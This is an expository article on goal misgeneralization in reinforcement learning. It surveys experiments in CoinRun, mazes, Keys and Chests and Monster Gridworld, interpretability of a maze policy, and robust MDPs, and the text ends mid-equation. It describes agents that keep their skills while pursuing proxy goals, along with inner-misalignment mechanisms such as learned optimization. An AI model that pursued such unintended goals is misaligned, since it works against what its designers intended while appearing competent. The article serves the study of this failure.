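# Why training for robust dynamics does not correct a wrongly learned goal

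## How an agent can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a situation unlike its training acts as competently as before but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level,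 and often ran straight past the coin.

To make an agent's behaviour hold up under new conditions, engineers vary the physics, the layout or the opponents during training, or train the agent under the worst conditions they can find. Whether these methods would have led the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin depends on which conditions vary.

### States, rewards and levels

A state describes the environment completely at one moment: in CoinRun, the positions of the character, the enemies, the obstacles and the coin. An action is one of the moves open to the agent. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, such as how far a jump carries or which way an enemy turns. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, and the return of an episode is the sum of those numbers, with later ones counting for less:

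$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The dynamics and often the policy involve chance, so training usually maximizes the expected return. States, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

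A game such as CoinRun contains many of these processes because its software generates new layouts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls each concrete version a level, $\theta$, with its own starting conditions and dynamics. It writes $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under reward function $R$. The superscript is needed because two different reward functions can be used to score the same policy. A distribution shift is a difference between the levels an agent meets in training and those it meets in deployment. The shift in CoinRun was modest, since the coin moved but jumping, falling and colliding worked as before.

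### Two ways to fail in a new level

Suppose an agent has learned to solve a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal square, and the maze then changes. Langosco and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. The agent may find the goal wherever it now is. It may wander at random or get stuck when it starts from a new square, because it memorized a sequence of moves, which is a capability failure. Or it may reliably travel to the square where the goal used to be, which is goal misgeneralization.

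*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed its new partner and repeatedly collected penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned it a reward of 0 or 1. Incompetence causes accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer into states that are arbitrarily bad by the intended goal, so both groups of researchers consider goal misgeneralization potentially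 the more dangerous failure.

In 2018, before the experiments, Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which an agent does not behave capably in a novel situation, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount. A year later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposed a mechanism. Training might produce a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective, and this objective might match the training reward only on the training distribution. In its toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Faced with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to whatever is red. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the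 same project, argued that robustness needs two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, because a system can be robust on one but not the other. Mikulik conceded that nobody had an obvious way to measure the axes. The first experimental work, including the abstract of *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey), used the name "objective robustness failures"; the term "goal misgeneralization" came from Shah and colleagues. Both 2022 papers dropped the assumption of an internal search and define the failure by behaviour alone.

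### Dynamics, reward and a network that mixes them

Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals in reinforcement learning roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding its reward function. In CoinRun, an agent needs to learn both how far a jump carries, which is part of the dynamics, and that coins give reward. This distinction helps explain the CoinRun result. Moving the coin doesn't change the gravity or the enemies, so what the agent learned about them still holds, but it also learned that reward lies at the right-hand end of the level, which is no longer true.

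Skills and goals are only roughly separable, though. A program that plans with an explicit model might store its dynamics and its reward function separately, and an engineer could then replace the reward and keep the model. The CoinRun agent was a single network that turned pixels into actions, and training altered it in whatever way raised the return. Training did not require the network to store knowledge of jumping separately from knowledge of coins. A habit like "go right, and jump when something is in the way" serves as both a skill and a goal.

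Decision trees are easier to read than neural networks, and one of them shows how hard it can be to separate a wrong goal from a missing skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) examines a decision tree policy trained to cross a small grid with lava in it. The tree had essentially learned to keep an empty space on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. This solved the training grid exactly but gave the agent no general rule for reaching the goal. The case study counts this as goal misgeneralization, but the tree had not learned to get around lava either, so one could just as well call it a missing skill.

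An agent's choice of goals also depends on its skills. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets and then pursue them. It accepts the division between goals and skills as a sensible description of behaviour, but points out that judging a target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it. An agent that understands dynamics poorly will therefore choose bad targets as well as fail to reach good ones.

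Some commenters on *2-D Robustness* go further and doubt that a policy can be split into a planner and a reward function at all. An observer who assumes that a bad planner is good will infer a reward function that the planner was never given. The reply in the same discussion is that observers seldom have to rely on behaviour alone. They can run experiments, such as briefly retraining the system to see whether it could have done better. This seems right, and one of the two published definitions includes such an experiment.

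### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of what an agent did. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On one explanation $\tau$ came from an "agent", something that pursues a reward function; on the other it came from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

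$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward function $R$ or rule $d$ is beforehand. The term $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$ is the probability that rule $d$ produces $\tau$. A common choice for $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with the reward it collects. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. Bayes' rule then ranks the reward functions the policy might be pursuing.

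They checked this in a small grid, with one candidate reward function for each accessible square, which gives a reward of 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. The table lists their results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
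| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Solves the maze for any start and goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison clearly identifies the capability failure, but it does not separate the misguided policy from the robust one. Both are clearly goal-directed, so only the low-reward requirement distinguishes them. Including the device explanation also helps prevent the word "goal" from being applied trivially. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap can be said to optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

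The definition is hard to apply outside a toy grid. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is difficult to write down and that the sums quickly become intractable, so they inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its behaviour. The definition also sets no threshold for "low" reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers one possible standard, comparing an agent's performance with the value that results if no agent is deployed. By that standard, the agent that follows the anti-expert into penalties does harm, while an agent that misses the coin is only useless.

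Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if it can be made to do the task well there with little tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning can be further training on a small amount of data or a change of prompt. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition covers any learning system, not only reinforcement learning, and does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

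The added capability condition changes how some cases are classified. Suppose the coin in a CoinRun level is on a high ledge that takes a kind of jump the agent never learned, and the agent ignores the coin and runs to the end. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent's reward is low and it is obviously heading somewhere. It is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because no quick tuning would get the agent onto the ledge. Their definition fits the practical question better, because practice at jumping might help with the ledge but would not help an agent that runs past a coin lying in its path. Its weak point is the word "quickly", which they don't quantify, and they call their account of capability provisional.

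### How this differs from a badly specified reward

An agent can also go wrong because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. If they had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the end of the level when they wanted it to collect coins, an agent that ran past the coin would be doing what it was rewarded for. In the actual experiment, the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin. Applying the unchanged training reward function to the agent's behaviour in deployment distinguishes the two cases, because the unwanted behaviour scores high if the reward was misspecified and low if the goal misgeneralized.

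Shah and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where all the feedback is correct but there is too little of it to rule out other goals. Researchers often call the first problem outer misalignment, a gap between what the designers want and the objective they write down, and the second inner misalignment, a gap between that written objective and the one the system's behaviour reveals.

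To tell whether an agent learned the wrong goal despite a correct reward, one has to know what the reward was, and sometimes that is unclear. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful requests, so that it learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues therefore list it only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization.

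### Levels that tell two goals apart

Both definitions apply to behaviour that someone has already observed. Predicting what a training method will do to a wrong goal requires a property of the levels themselves, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues define. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde R$, such as reaching the end of the level, is also optimal for the intended goal $R$. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ performs badly on $R$.

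Their running example is a mouse in a maze. The intended goal pays 1 for reaching the cheese; the proxy goal pays 1 for reaching the top-left corner for the first time. Two open grids of nine squares are enough to show the difference, with M for the mouse and C for the cheese, and with the episode continuing after the mouse has eaten:

```
non-distinguishing      distinguishing

     C . .                  . . C
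     . . .                  . . .
     . . M                  . . M
```

With $\gamma=0.9$, every policy that reaches the corner of the left-hand grid in the minimum of four moves earns $0.9^3\approx0.73$ by either goal, which is the best possible, because the corner and the cheese are the same square. In the right-hand grid, the best policy for the intended goal goes up twice and earns 0.9. A mouse that goes left along the bottom row, then up to the corner, and stays there is still optimal for the proxy goal but earns 0 by the intended one. A mouse that goes up the right-hand side and then along the top also reaches the corner in four moves, but it picks up the cheese on the way, so it is optimal for both goals. The definition refers to *some* policy because a distinguishing level makes it possible for training to count against the proxy goal, but a particular corner-seeking mouse may still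 lose no reward.

In symbols, a level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

and, for a constant $C\ge 0$, it is $C$-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\not\subseteq\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\}$$

The set in braces contains the policies that come within $C$ of the best possible return. The right-hand grid is $C$-distinguishing for every $C$ below 0.9. When $C=0$, every level falls into one class or the other. Some levels fall into neither when $C$ is larger, because pursuing the proxy goal there reduces the return only slightly.

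Whether a level is distinguishing depends on how well a mouse pursuing the proxy goal does on the intended goal, not the reverse. Suppose a corridor is one square wide, with the mouse at one end, the corner at the other, and the cheese halfway. A mouse that eats the cheese and stops achieves the intended goal but fails the proxy goal. The level is still non-distinguishing, because any mouse that heads straight for the corner gets the cheese as early as possible, so training there gives it no reason to change. Moving the cheese away from the corner therefore usually makes a level distinguishing, but not always. Making the floor slippery or firm never does while the cheese is in the corner, because the two goals still reward the same policies.

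Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the dangerous kind of distribution shift with two numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, where all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is "proxy-distinguishing" if $\alpha<\beta$, and they worry most about the case where $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was exactly 0.

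*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter, symmetrical condition, under which two goals are ambiguous over a set of training situations if they have exactly the same optimal policies in each. If the goals differ enough in some situation outside that set, a lemma shows that some robustly capable agent does well by the intended goal throughout training and very badly by it in the new situation. The lemma does not show that training will find such an agent.

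Why training produces an agent that pursues the wrong goal is less settled. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions. Some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later, and the training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent tends to memorize short sequences of actions and fails in new levels. The variety that engineers add to build skill therefore also helps make it possible for the agent to pursue the wrong goal competently. The two conditions are not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often.

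## What agents learned in CoinRun and similar games

Most of the standard examples of goal misgeneralization come from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that includes CoinRun. Researchers built Procgen to make agents learn general skills instead of memorizing moves. Langosco and colleagues altered several of its games so that another goal coincided with the reward during training but not in the test levels.

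### A coin that never moves

The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, and touching it ended the episode. The agent saw the screen as pixels and had no memory of earlier frames. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that collects a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place that the character could reach.

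Agents from several training runs all tended to run on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues counted one kind of failure, dying or getting stuck, in levels like those used in training, and the other, missing the coin, in levels where the coin had been moved. Agents missed the coin much less often when a few of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds. Their agents also ran to the end of the level when the coin was in the middle, so the failure isn't specific to PPO or to networks without memory.

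### How often an agent touches the coin by accident

A character that runs from one end of a level to the other will hit many coins without aiming for them. In *CoinRun*, a paper that mainly presents a proprietary method called ACE for correcting the failure, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They trained a standard agent by the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. They also ran a policy that had learned nothing and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points fewer.

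Without the second figure, 59% could be mistaken for evidence that the agent usually goes for the coin. The miss rate is just as easy to misread. An agent that ran for the right-hand end in every level and touched coins as often as the untrained policy would still collect the coin in more than half of the levels. Someone who counted its misses would conclude that its goal had misgeneralized less than half the time, even though it had the wrong goal in every level.

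The 3.63 points are probably not noise, since over 50,000 levels the standard error of the agent's score is only about 0.2 points. They could mean that the coin attracts the agent slightly. Suppose the agent aims for the coin in a share $q$ of levels and always gets it there, and otherwise does exactly as well as the untrained policy. Then

$$q+(1-q)\times 0.5550=0.5913,\qquad q\approx 0.08$$

so aiming for the coin in about one level in twelve would account for the whole difference. But better survival would account for it too, without any aiming, because the untrained policy blunders into monsters and lava. Armstrong and colleagues find this second explanation plausible. They show a level in which the trained agent jumps over and over at the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it. Their comparison can't settle the matter, though, because the two policies differ in skill as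 well as in goal.

A fairer comparison tests the same agent with the coin visible and with it hidden. When Shah and colleagues did this, their agents earned nearly the same reward either way. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the coin less often than that. (Their figures differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two groups used different baselines.) So seeing the coin made almost no difference in one experiment and may have made some in the other. It is fair to say that the agent ignores the coin if this means that the coin's position has little effect on where the agent goes, but claiming that the network has learned nothing about coins would be too strong.

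### Cheese in the corner and a line of the wrong colour

In the original Maze game, a mouse has to find cheese placed at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze. When they moved it to random spots for the test, the mouse still ran to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later found the same kind of failure in their own grid worlds.

In CoinRun and in this maze, the agent learned to go to a place when the designers wanted it to reach an object. Another version of the maze tested color against shape. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at random spots. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). "Reach the line" and "reach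 the yellow thing" earned exactly the same reward in training, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

The 89% is also weaker evidence that the agent preferred colour to shape than it seems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the images the agent received. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about 20%. In many of the test mazes, then, the agent probably couldn't see the red line, so it wasn't choosing colour over shape when it went to the gem.

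### Keys, shields and trees

The proxies in CoinRun and the mazes fitted the training reward perfectly, but the fit was looser in Keys and Chests. In this game, the agent walks through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could focus on finding keys and rely on coming across enough chests. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still made an effort to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and did this for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened.

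Collecting useless keys is usually a milder failure than missing the coin, because an agent that then opens every chest loses only time. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of the last chest by about 5%. Their agent earned much less in the test mazes than in training, but the useless keys may explain only part of that drop, because the two kinds of maze may also differ in how many chests any agent could open.

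Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten seeds for each length. They dropped the best and worst seed and tested the other eight in 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

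Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents with the shortest training episodes had hardly any experience of a grid without them. In the long test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields that were now useless. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to prevent this. Those agents behaved almost identically to the 200-step ones, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

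In principle, the 25-step agents had the information they needed, since they earned points for the some apples they ate and never for a shield. But a constant preference for shields loses very little reward in a short episode, so training put little pressure on the agents to drop it. The failure was also partial, since the 25-step agents still pursued apples as well as shields. Nobody had to rearrange the grid to expose the failure, because the agents created the new situation themselves by getting rid of the monsters.

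The same thing happens during training itself in another of Shah and colleagues' grids, where the agent earns 1 point for every tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster the more of them are standing. With $n$ trees left out of a maximum of ten, the probability that a new one appears is

$$r(n)=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right)$$

which comes to about 0.22 for five trees, 0.09 for one, and one in a million for none. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always pays. Once it becomes skilled, it clears the whole grid and then earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave some trees standing. Shah and colleagues count the deforestation as goal misgeneralization, because all the experience up to that point fitted "chop as fast as possible" as well as "chop sustainably". One could equally call it ordinary trial and error, since the reward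 eventually corrected the mistake. It could not do so when they set the minimum growth rate to zero: the agent still cut down the last tree, and no more ever grew.

### Why the reward leaves the choice open

PPO learns only from the agent's observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Suppose one policy heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end of the level, but both choose the same actions in every state that comes up in training. They produce the same episodes and earn the same returns, so the reward does not favor either one, even though the designers specified the coin when they programmed it. In Keys and Chests and in Monster Gridworld, policies that pursue the intended goal and the proxy do earn different returns, but the difference is small enough for the proxy to persist.

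Langosco and colleagues gave two necessary conditions for an agent to learn the wrong goal. The training levels must be varied, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward only in training. The proxy is necessary because an agent that earned a high reward in training must have been pursuing something correlated with that reward. Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost every practical task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They are not sufficient, however, because an agent trained under both can still learn to go for the coin.

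Langosco and colleagues argue that agents learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because of an inductive bias towards proxies that are simpler or more often rewarded. They compare this with evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but has produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. Food and love come up far more often and are easier to aim at. A proxy can even help a learner. They cite a 2010 study by Singh and others in which agents with limited experience or computing power often did better on the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it.

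The examples fit this account fairly well. An agent can run right without recognizing a coin. The network can get colour directly from pixel values, whereas it has to work out shape from several pixels at once. Opening a chest requires a key, so the agent picks up keys at least as often as it earns rewards, and earlier. But these explanations all came after the results, and one can nearly always find some sense in which the proxy an agent learned was the simple one. Better evidence comes from examining the agent's internals, repeating the training many times, or trying to predict the outcome.

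### The actor runs on where the critic would stop

PPO trains a network with two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the future return from the current state. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the actor does not use it when choosing actions. Langosco and colleagues used this division to study what each part of the CoinRun agent had learned.

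They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimate. The wall at the end showed up at least as strongly as the coin, although the maps alone don't rule out some influence from the coin.

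Then they let the character pass through the end wall. An actor trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or turned back after overshooting. Instead, it kept running right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far, while the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall. The actor behaved as if the goal was to move right, but the critic's estimates fitted the goal of being at the wall. So even if a critic learned the true value of the coin, the actor trained with it might still pursue something else.

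One can object that the agent never had a chance to learn to stop. In training, the episode ended as soon as the character touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had no experience of being at the end of a level while the game continued. Running on through the wall may only show a habit that training never corrected. The objection doesn't affect definitions based on behaviour, but it weakens the claim that the network represents "further right" as a goal.

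### Retraining with another random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek wanted to know why the maze agent had gone for the yellow gem. They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, where the objects had pure colours and never disappeared from view. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent needed to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Because an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, they counted an agent as fully committed to an object if it reached that object first in 80% of mazes.

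Researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between runs. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of these agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and had lost none of their skill. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem. The agents pursued different goals in the new mazes even though they had all been trained with the same reward, algorithm and type of maze.

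Their explanation starts with how the network receives a picture, as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and either works perfectly in training. On a black background, a yellow gem appears in the green grid but a red line doesn't. An agent that relies on the green grid will therefore choose the gem over the red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. If the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent sees two bright objects and may well choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape. The agent learned to look for something bright in the green grid, so neither description is quite right.

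This explains much of the agents' behaviour, but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used each agent's choice between a red and a green line to predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and this accounted for 56% of the variation. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents had trained on a red line against black, which is visible in only one grid and should have left them no choice. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they don't know why.

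Only one of 512 agents trained on a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a single trained system may therefore not show what the same procedure would produce the next time. How much this matters probably depends on the task. The CoinRun agents all ran right whatever the seed, which suggests that inductive bias strongly favours that proxy, whereas the choice between two equally good colour grids is close to random. The seed in the maze experiments fixed both the initial network and the training levels, so the results don't show which of the two caused the agents to differ.

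### A network that tracks the cheese and runs to the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, analyzed one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the mouse it controlled would come to a fork, with the cheese one way and the top-right corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the network did not ignore the cheese.

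Three distances correctly predicted the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the fork to the cheese measured both in steps and in a straight line. For the same number of steps from the fork, the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

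They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in eleven of them the high numbers mark where the cheese is. To check that the network uses this information, they replaced the numbers in those eleven channels with numbers from a different maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

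When the researchers set just one of 32,768 numbers, in one of the channels, to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and left the real cheese alone. This worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right-hand corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

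The network located the cheese and had the skill to reach it, but in some mazes it went to the corner anyway. That fits Shah and colleagues' requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task. We can't safely assume the same of the CoinRun agent, because its critic hardly responded to the coin, and the coin never moved in training, not even within a small region.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simple environment generally pursue a mixture of possible goals. They suggest that subtle features of the surroundings determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment, though they acknowledge that they often could not explain the choice. The distances used by Mini and colleagues are a concrete example of such features, but even these fail to predict nearly a fifth of the mouse's choices. Describing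 an agent as having a single proxy goal is therefore often a simplification.

### Predicting the goal from the training

If inductive bias determines which goal an agent learns, researchers should be able to measure that bias in some agents and use it to predict what others will do. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

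Agents were largely consistent in choosing between two unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training specified how to choose. For each of 298 agents, Brown and Young scored every object using three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally had more influence than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent that had trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things. One that had trained on a red diamond did the reverse. Brown and Young's model captures this with a table of numbers $M$. The entries on its diagonal measure how strongly each feature drives generalization, and the others measure how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. If $\phi$ lists the features of the training object and $\phi'$ those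 of a new one, and the agent starts with no preferences, the model gives the value of the new object as a fraction of the value of the old:

$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi)}=\frac{\phi'^{\top}M\,\phi}{\phi^{\top}M\,\phi}$$

The fitted table has 8.88 for cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamond. For a red cross, the denominator is $8.88+4.52-2\times0.41\approx12.57$, where the last term is the interaction between the two features. Working through the numerators in the same way gives these fractions:

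| New object | After training on a red cross | After training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, but blue | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Same colour, but a ring | 0.25 | 0.47 |

This kind of network responds so strongly to the cross that its shape outweighs its colour. It responds less to the diamond, so red narrowly outweighs its shape. The weakest feature was black, which is also the colour of the maze walls. These differences give "simpler or more favoured features" a measurable meaning, and the model also did well on agents that were not used to fit it.

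Agents trained to reach one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. A version of the model that used only the last training stage predicted choices clearly worse. Its average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones), was 0.207, compared with 0.153 for the full model and 0.368 for blind guessing. Ignoring only the order of the stages made little difference.

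The finding that agents usually prefer shape to colour seems to contradict the result from the maze with the yellow gem. The size of the objects in the images may explain much of the difference. Brown and Young's objects filled squares of 16 by 16 pixels, while those in the older maze often shrank to between one and four coloured pixels, which leaves very little shape to learn. Brown and Young used one network design and one algorithm, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's preferences, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent goes for.

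## What training against worst-case dynamics does to a wrong goal

In the experiments described so far, gravity and collisions worked the same way in testing as in training. Engineers often can't count on that. They estimate transition probabilities from limited data, or take them from a simulator that gets friction or mass slightly wrong, and the best policy for the estimated dynamics may do badly under the real ones. One remedy is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible dynamics. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out the theory at about the same time.

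### One reward function and many possible dynamics

A robust MDP has the states, actions, reward function and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but a whole set of transition dynamics in place of a single one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a recent introduction to the subject, calls this the uncertainty set and interprets it as all the transition probabilities that are plausible, for example because they fit the available data. Write $\mathcal U$ for the uncertainty set and $V^R(\pi;P)$ for the expected return under dynamics $P$. The objective is

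$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;V^R(\pi;P)$$

Training against worst-case dynamics is a game between a designer, who picks a policy, and an adversary, who then picks the dynamics under which that policy earns the least reward. The adversary controls only the dynamics, $P$, so the reward function stays the same throughout. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) formally defines the problem with a set of transition models but only one reward function.

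In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

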